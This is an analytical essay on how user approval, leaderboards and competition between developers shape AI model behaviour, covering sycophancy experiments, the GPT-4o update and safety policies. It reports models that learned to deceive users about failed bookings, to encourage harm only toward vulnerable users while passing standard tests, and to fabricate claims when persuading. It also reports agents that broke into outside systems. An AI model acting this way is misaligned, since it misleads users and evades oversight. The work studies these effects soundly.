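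The bacteria experiment shows that a trait that disadvantages its carriers can become rarer within every group and still become more common overall. The simulated race gives tentative evidence that people respond to the risks a rival takes and to their own position in the race. Neither experiment measures how strongly these forces act on AI developers, whose mistakes can harm people with no stake in the race. A version of the game in which a setback took money from a third participant would come closer to measuring this, particularly if only some pairs had to compensate that participant.

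## Experiments on what users reward and what that does to models

Unlike the volunteers in the simulated race, who knew what each move could earn them, people who ask a chatbot for advice often can't tell whether the answer was good. Competition for users' approval could therefore spread models that please people while harming them or someone else. For this to happen, users must prefer such models, and training or selection for approval must produce them. Researchers have tested users' preferences on real people, but they have tested the effects of training and selection almost entirely on AI systems that simulate people.

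### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done. The models did so 49 percent more often than people did. They sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

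Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

Participants rated the approving answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the approving chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13 percent higher. They also became more convinced that they had been right. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 10 percent lower in the live chats and up to 28 percent lower in the imagined disputes. Part of the harm therefore falls on the other person in the dispute, who doesn't get an apology and had no say in which chatbot to use.

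The disapproving chatbot was a harsh comparison, however. In the live chats, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). That was defensible in the imagined disputes, where the crowd had found the person at fault. But the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, and a chatbot that condemns everyone will often be wrong about those, so some of the preference for the approving version may have been sound judgment. The experiments had no neutral version, though Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral answers as approval.

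In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

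In another of their experiments, users rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support and validation, but about the same for practical advice. So people can prefer a flattering chatbot without thinking it gives better advice.

This work found a small harm. After three weeks of conversations about personal matters, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not spend less time with other people.

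### Decisions with a right answer or money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reported a more encouraging result. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest a sum of money, how much to give a stranger or what tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

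The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased that share to 77 percent.

Even so, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Among participants who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also made answers more accurate on questions that had a correct one. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the conversations outweighed the flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

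Sycophancy still had an effect. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about as wide as when people decided alone. It also tended to improve accuracy less than the ordinary chatbot while making people more certain of their answers.

Users didn't reward the extra flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on 5-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. Their choice had a small chance of taking effect. All three differences are tiny. GPT-5.2's advantage over the older GPT-4o was roughly three times as large on each measure, so a developer could easily make up for some excess flattery by releasing a better model.

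### Some validation, but not ever more

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Interpersonal conflicts | Personal advice | Economic and social decisions |
| Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | One that disapproves | One neutral, one challenging | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic one |
| Measure of preference | Ratings and stated intention to return | Choice of which chatbot to continue with | Ratings and choice of chatbot for a later task |
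| Users preferred | The sycophantic one | The sycophantic one | The ordinary one, by a little |

These results are compatible if the appeal of validation rises steeply between condemnation and mild support and then levels off. Cheng and colleagues compared condemnation with mild support. Conlon and Schwardmann started from a chatbot that was already quite supportive, and they suggest that existing models may be close to the level of support people like best. The public backlash in 2025 against an unusually flattering update to OpenAI's GPT-4o also suggests this.

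The difference in topics could also explain the results. People want the right number when they work out a tax bill, but may mainly want to feel understood when they describe a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could distort choices more where people's identity or self-image is involved. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to offer several levels of flattery on both kinds of topic, which none of these studies did.

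The findings about harm conflict less than they seem to, because Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares AI advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compare two kinds of AI advice. Advice from an ordinary chatbot can be better than no advice but worse than advice from a less flattering chatbot.

Users are also poor at recognizing sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites other experiments in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased. This weakens the protection that competition could offer, because the theorems showing that rival providers serve users well assume that users can broadly tell what is good for them.

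None of these experiments measured growth. A higher rating or a stated wish to come back doesn't show how many people would leave one company's chatbot for another's, so we can't use their results as fitness differences in the Price equation.

### Whether models are becoming more flattering

If users do reward flattery, newer models might flatter more. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But 65 percent of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the flattering version. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to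 become as sycophantic as the flattering version.

This is good evidence against a rapid drift towards flattery, at least in advice about decisions. It is weaker evidence about long personal conversations, because Conlon and Schwardmann scored only each model's first reply to questions about their thirty tasks. The comparison also counts every model once, however many people use it, so it can detect developers changing their models between versions (transmission) but not users moving between models (selection).

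A flat trend in flattery could mean that users don't want more of it, or that they do and developers are holding it back. Conlon and Schwardmann's ratings support the first explanation for practical decisions. The preferences that Ibrahim and colleagues found don't rule out the second explanation for personal advice.

Users' tastes can also influence new models because developers commonly train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of such choices. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure towards flattery in this data is therefore uneven, and its effect depends on how well training can detect where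 it occurs.

### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, users asked it to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Because they couldn't see the failure, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

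In the most worrying version, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, answering everyone else appropriately. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. A finding that the average user doesn't want more flattery is therefore only limited reassurance, because a model that adapts to each user can flatter only those who reward it.

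Adding safety examples as a remedy had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to screen out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it led the trained model to stop lying about bookings and start talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful answers. Their results show how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how many real people would rate answers this way.

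### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) added competition between messages. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

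El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discarded the losing version and trained the model to reproduce the one most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

The table gives the results for text feedback on new items. The win rate is how often the trained model's message beat the untrained model's, so 50 percent means no improvement. The other columns give the share of messages with each fault before and after training, according to another AI model, GPT-4o.

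| Task and fault | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: fault | Llama: win rate | Llama: fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
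| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Faults became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, and rejection fine-tuning gave a similar pattern. The paper's summary makes this sound more dramatic. It reports a 7.5 percent boost in engagement alongside a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, which refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. It also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. The "sales", "votes" and "engagement" are all choices by simulated people between two texts.

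Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen hardly improved at sales, yet its pitches became more misleading. Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation. El and Zou do not report a comparison model trained on randomly chosen versions, so some of the change may have come from training a model on its own writing rather than from the audience's preferences.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The judge looked for figures that were not in the source, such as a post's count of 80 deaths when the article gave at least 78. El and Zou checked the judge by hand on 20 examples for each fault, ten of them clean, and it mostly agreed with them. But ten clean examples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, and most of the measured rates are only a few percent.

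Another weakness is that the simulated audience consisted of short character sketches, some from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and so on), the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation still increased by 18 percent on average and populist language by 19 percent, but election disinformation showed no average change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6 percent.

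In a test with 38 real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the figure for the simulated audience. This confirms that the trained model's pitches were more appealing, but not that the misleading ones were the reason. The participants also never received a product. A real buyer who was promised a silicone watch case and got something else could return it and leave a bad review. But a reader who sees an inflated death toll probably never finds out, so people are more likely to punish deception in sales than in news or politics.

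### Honest persuasion also pays

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) uses a setting where fabrication is easier to check, based on records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One AI model acted as the prosecutor and another as a juror, who gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so any claim that went beyond it was a fabrication. The prosecutor's training reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's estimate rose.

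With a skeptical juror who started at 10 percent, training raised the smaller prosecutor's average result from 59 to 96 percent. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication also carried over to tasks outside the training, in which the model played a seller arranging house viewings or a nutritionist giving advice. The audience was again artificial, and the same model served as both juror and judge of what was fabricated.

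Wei and colleagues then examined which tactics correlated with success across 8,800 trials. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and false information were among the most strongly correlated, but logical argument also worked. Selection for persuasiveness alone therefore favors any tactic that works and is easy to learn, whether or not it is honest, and nothing in the reward made the model prefer the honest ones.

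The best compromise Wei and colleagues found between persuasiveness and honesty combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. Training the model to recognize fabrications did not reliably help by itself. They found it difficult to make a model both highly persuasive and honest, so a developer that adds the penalty may lose customers who want a model that is good at selling.

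## Records of deployed chatbots: user choice against developer intent

In April 2025 OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on users' ratings, tested the new version on users, and released it because they liked it. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw it because it flattered users too much.

To judge whether users pull a model away from what its developer intended, we need a record of that intention. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a set of principles for how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI's employees did not all want the same thing. Product staff measured success partly by how often people came back to ChatGPT, while a team called Model Behavior was responsible for its tone. "Developer intent" here means the published principles, regardless of what individual employees wanted.

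### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI had already updated it several times. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

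*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision to release the update, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

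OpenAI's Model Behavior team thought the model HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. The company's release process had no sycophancy test that could have supported their concern, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI said it released HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company knew it was risking sycophancy and still based its decision on the user data.

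Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on the Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users approved of HH in the tests but condemned it in public. Flattery may please people at first but annoy them when it is repeated. Alternatively, the people who complained may have been unusual, while most users enjoyed the praise. OpenAI's two accounts give no figures for HH's lead in the tests or its usage while it was live, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

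In the Price equation, both the update and its withdrawal count as transmission, even though users' approval had picked HH from several candidates.

The withdrawal also left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI went back to a late-March version known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. This resembles what geneticists call hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome.

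### Withdrawal, return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days, Sam Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers and said OpenAI would watch how many people used it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss" in an interview for *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) and said OpenAI was working to give GPT-5 some of the old model's warmth.

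In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week by late 2025, the number is 800,000.

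The 0.1 percent figure probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers, who also had to select it over the default. If one user in twenty pays, for example, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of those who could choose it.

Some people who liked GPT-4o's manner tried to make their own versions of it by training other models on its outputs, which were still available to software developers. The effort was small, but it was reproduction outside the developer's control, which makes it an exception to Boudry and Friederich's picture of developers as breeders who decide which models have successors.

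OpenAI itself carried more of GPT-4o's character into later models. It says feedback from the model's fans "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm and pick styles such as "friendly". A warm model need not be sycophantic, since it can kindly tell someone that their plan is bad. But the preferences of a small group of users influenced models that hundreds of millions of people use.

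### Whether less flattery cost OpenAI users

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in late April 2025, according to OpenAI. Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* reported 700 million by August, and the Times reported 800 million in November. Use kept growing after the less flattering GPT-5 became the default, which is evidence that a developer can keep its users without flattering them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also rated GPT-5.2 above GPT-4o for help with practical decisions.

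However, growth slowed to 14 percent after the change, from 40 percent between April and August. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goal, given in an accompanying memo, was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

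The growth figures are consistent with Turley's alarm if rivals were growing faster. The slowdown could have come from GPT-5's manner, better competing products or a shrinking supply of new customers. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to GPT-4o or GPT-5 and compare how many left. It runs tests of this kind before releases but publishes few of the results.

### Targets for daily use

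In early 2023, Turley's team began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. OpenAI now describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That must often be true, but compulsive users raise the return rate just as satisfied users do.

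OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often. But if the company's target is daily use, these users still count as successes.

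Companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, raised the problem earlier. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating such companions, was using OpenAI's technology, and many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow this. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

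By late 2025 OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, and in January 2026 it was still working on an adult version of ChatGPT. OpenAI describes this as treating adults like adults. Whatever the motive, its published rules moved towards what some customers wanted. Comparing a model only with its developer's current rules would miss this kind of change, because the model can comply perfectly with the rewritten rules.

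Advertising may increase the pressure to prolong conversations. OpenAI introduced ads to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). When a user pays a flat fee, an extra conversation uses computing power and brings in no extra money, though frequent users may be more likely to renew. With ads, longer use can earn money directly. This incentive isn't evidence that OpenAI has trained its models to prolong conversations.

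User choice also affects traits other than flattery, such as how long a model reasons. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings after observing that users preferred faster responses. Less reasoning may make some answers worse, and users who never see the slower answer can't compare the two. OpenAI also accidentally reduced the reasoning time at a setting meant for longer reasoning, then restored it, so people who wanted more careful answers could still ask for them.

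### What the lawsuits allege

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and by July 2026 the case was heading for a jury trial, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026).

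Eight US states filed their own suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that it sought to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and the eight suits are not independent investigations, because the states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages.

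The states describe a deliberate strategy, but what employees told the Times about HH also fits a less deliberate process, in which the company chose the version that people returned to and learned afterwards why they had liked it. The same kind of model could spread either way, though the distinction may matter to a court.

Some of the alleged harm falls on people who weren't using the chatbot. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to murder him. If such suits succeed, OpenAI would have to pay damages for harm that its ratings and return rates don't measure. Lawsuits might also uncover the missing evidence, since plaintiffs can ask courts to order companies to hand over internal test results.

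### Leaderboards ranked by votes

Developers also compete for votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website that since 2023 has shown visitors two anonymous answers to a question and asked which is better. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. The chance that one model beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of votes. A high rank brings publicity, so voters can influence which developers grow.

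*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests. Some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions, and only the version they chose to release needed a public score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but the team also included academics from five universities.

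Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions raises a developer's score partly through luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four rival models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising.

The likely size of this advantage is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures can't be right under the same assumptions, because testing more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would mean winning 51.6 percent of votes instead of half. Arena has a reputation to defend, but it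 is right that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in.

New votes do not remove a real difference in what voters like. Suppose the appeal of 27 versions follows a bell curve. The most appealing version will be about two standard deviations above the average. If appeal and flattery have a correlation of 0.5, that version will also be about one standard deviation more flattering than average, even if nobody aimed for flattery.

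Arena argues that helping developers find their best models is good, and that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. This answers the complaint about fairness but does not show that the version voters like best is also the most accurate or the safest. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena had ignored, in its reply, the incentive to game the rankings when a developer can keep its other scores unpublished.

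Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena's data. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on different data mixtures and compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

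The training more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge. The small losses on MMLU followed no steady pattern, so they are poor evidence that pleasing voters makes a model less knowledgeable. As Arena pointed out, an AI model judged the answers to the 500 Arena-style questions, so the experiment doesn't measure human votes.

Llama 4 is a clearer case of a developer catering to voters. Willison recorded that Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena then said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of its contests, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the model's answers were consistently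 longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

The version that Meta released to the public lacked this style. AIChief (2025) reports that it ranked below older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it. Meta had tailored a model to voters and publicized its score, but gave customers a different model. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than HH that users' tastes change the models people actually use. Arena later promised to mark a new model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

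### Customers who want a model to stay the same

A company that builds software on a chatbot model may care more about whether the model will behave the same way next month than about its charm. Willison (2025) wrote in March that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o was risky to build software on because OpenAI tended to change it without warning. He welcomed OpenAI's plan to offer the latest improvements in a date-stamped version.

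OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for the changing version of GPT-4o and $2.50 for the regular one, so this demand doesn't show that businesses pay extra for reliability. But OpenAI treated business customers' need for continuity differently from ordinary subscribers'. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to software developers. According to OpenAI, business and education customers could also keep using it in their custom chatbots until April 3, 2026, seven weeks after ordinary subscribers lost it.

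A business that stays on a fixed version avoids an update like HH, but it also misses later corrections. If that version flatters people, the business's customers will keep getting flattery after the developer has fixed the problem in a later version.

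## Company decisions: developers that paid for safety others shared

When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it mainly helped its own users. A developer that delays a model because it might help someone build a weapon also protects people who use other companies' products or no AI at all. Because the delay sets back only that developer, it will probably lose ground unless customers, recruits or governments make up the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have faced this problem several times since 2025, in their written policies and in decisions about particular models.

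### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company deals with AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. When OpenAI revised it that April, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that adjusting didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

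Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. One worry is that if all the leading developers had such a clause, a single careless release would allow each of them to lower its safeguards to just above the careless company's.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk partly addresses this worry. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for making a weapon, a refusal from ChatGPT protects few people. But the reasoning works less well for accidents, because carelessness at OpenAI would still add to the risk a careless rival creates. If two companies each run a system with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75 percent, nearly twice the risk from one system.

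A clause like this could also discourage carelessness, because a company gains less by cutting safety if its rivals will do the same. It resembles a strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated race that starts with Safe and then copies the rival. A player using that strategy returns to Safe when the rival does, but none of OpenAI's four conditions covers restoring the original requirements.

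In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It moved away from such firm commitments in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. The level of catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

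The original promise was also conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, explained in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that in earlier versions the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and the company updated the policy again on May 26.

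Anthropic's argument is about selection between developers, and a simple example shows when it works. Suppose a careful developer and two rivals each have a third of all use. If safe models account for 90 percent of the careful developer's use and 50 percent of each rival's, they account for about 63 percent of use across the industry.

| What the careful developer does | What the rivals do | Industry's safe share |
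|---|---|---|
| Pauses and loses half its customers | Split those customers and change nothing | 57% |
| Relaxes its safe share to 80% and keeps its customers | Change nothing | 60% |
| Pauses and loses half its customers | Split those customers, and one raises its safe share to 70% | 65% |

If the rivals ignore the pause, the careful developer does less damage by relaxing its standards than by pausing. But if one rival responds by raising its safe share by more than 8 percentage points, pausing does less damage. The argument for relaxing therefore depends on a prediction of how rivals will respond. Any developer can use this argument, and each has a financial reason to believe it is the careful one.

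### A model for selected customers

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had AI of similar ability. It gave up sales to everyone else. Each repaired program is safer for all its users, including those who have never paid Anthropic. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, were among its partners.

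However, Anthropic kept some of the benefit. The partners were large potential customers, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell also advertises its capabilities. The defenders' head start would last only until another developer sold a comparable model, so its value to the public depended partly on Anthropic's rivals.

Anthropic kept growing despite the limited release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that the company was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic might have grown faster with a general release, but its growth rules out the simplest prediction, that a developer which withholds its best model will start to shrink.

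### Statements and delays in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had given a similar diagnosis in February. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

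The statement required little of the companies, because it committed none of them to slow down, but it could still help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In the race modelled by Han and colleagues, a team that is sure its rival is acting safely will do the same when the risk of a setback is high, but at lower risks penalties for cheating are also needed.

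Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had actually paused some training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, after several of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorized actions during a security test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers onto security work, starting in April.

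The developers also had self-interested reasons to pause. A company whose agents attack outsiders can expect lawsuits and nervous customers, and both developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares. Nolan thought they were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. Because both slowed at about the same time, each risked losing less to the other.

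Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in a Formula One race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The comparison fails, as Siegler partly acknowledged, because no formal agreement held the AI companies back, so any developer that kept training at full speed could have overtaken both of them.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Amodei cited AI's growing role in building its own successors and the break-in at Hugging Face, which other developers should treat as if it had happened to them. The essay proposed three steps:

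- Every leading developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would probably need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
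- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify compliance.

Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time to make AI safer without losing commercial advantage. This fits the theory, because a delay shared by all rivals doesn't change their relative growth.

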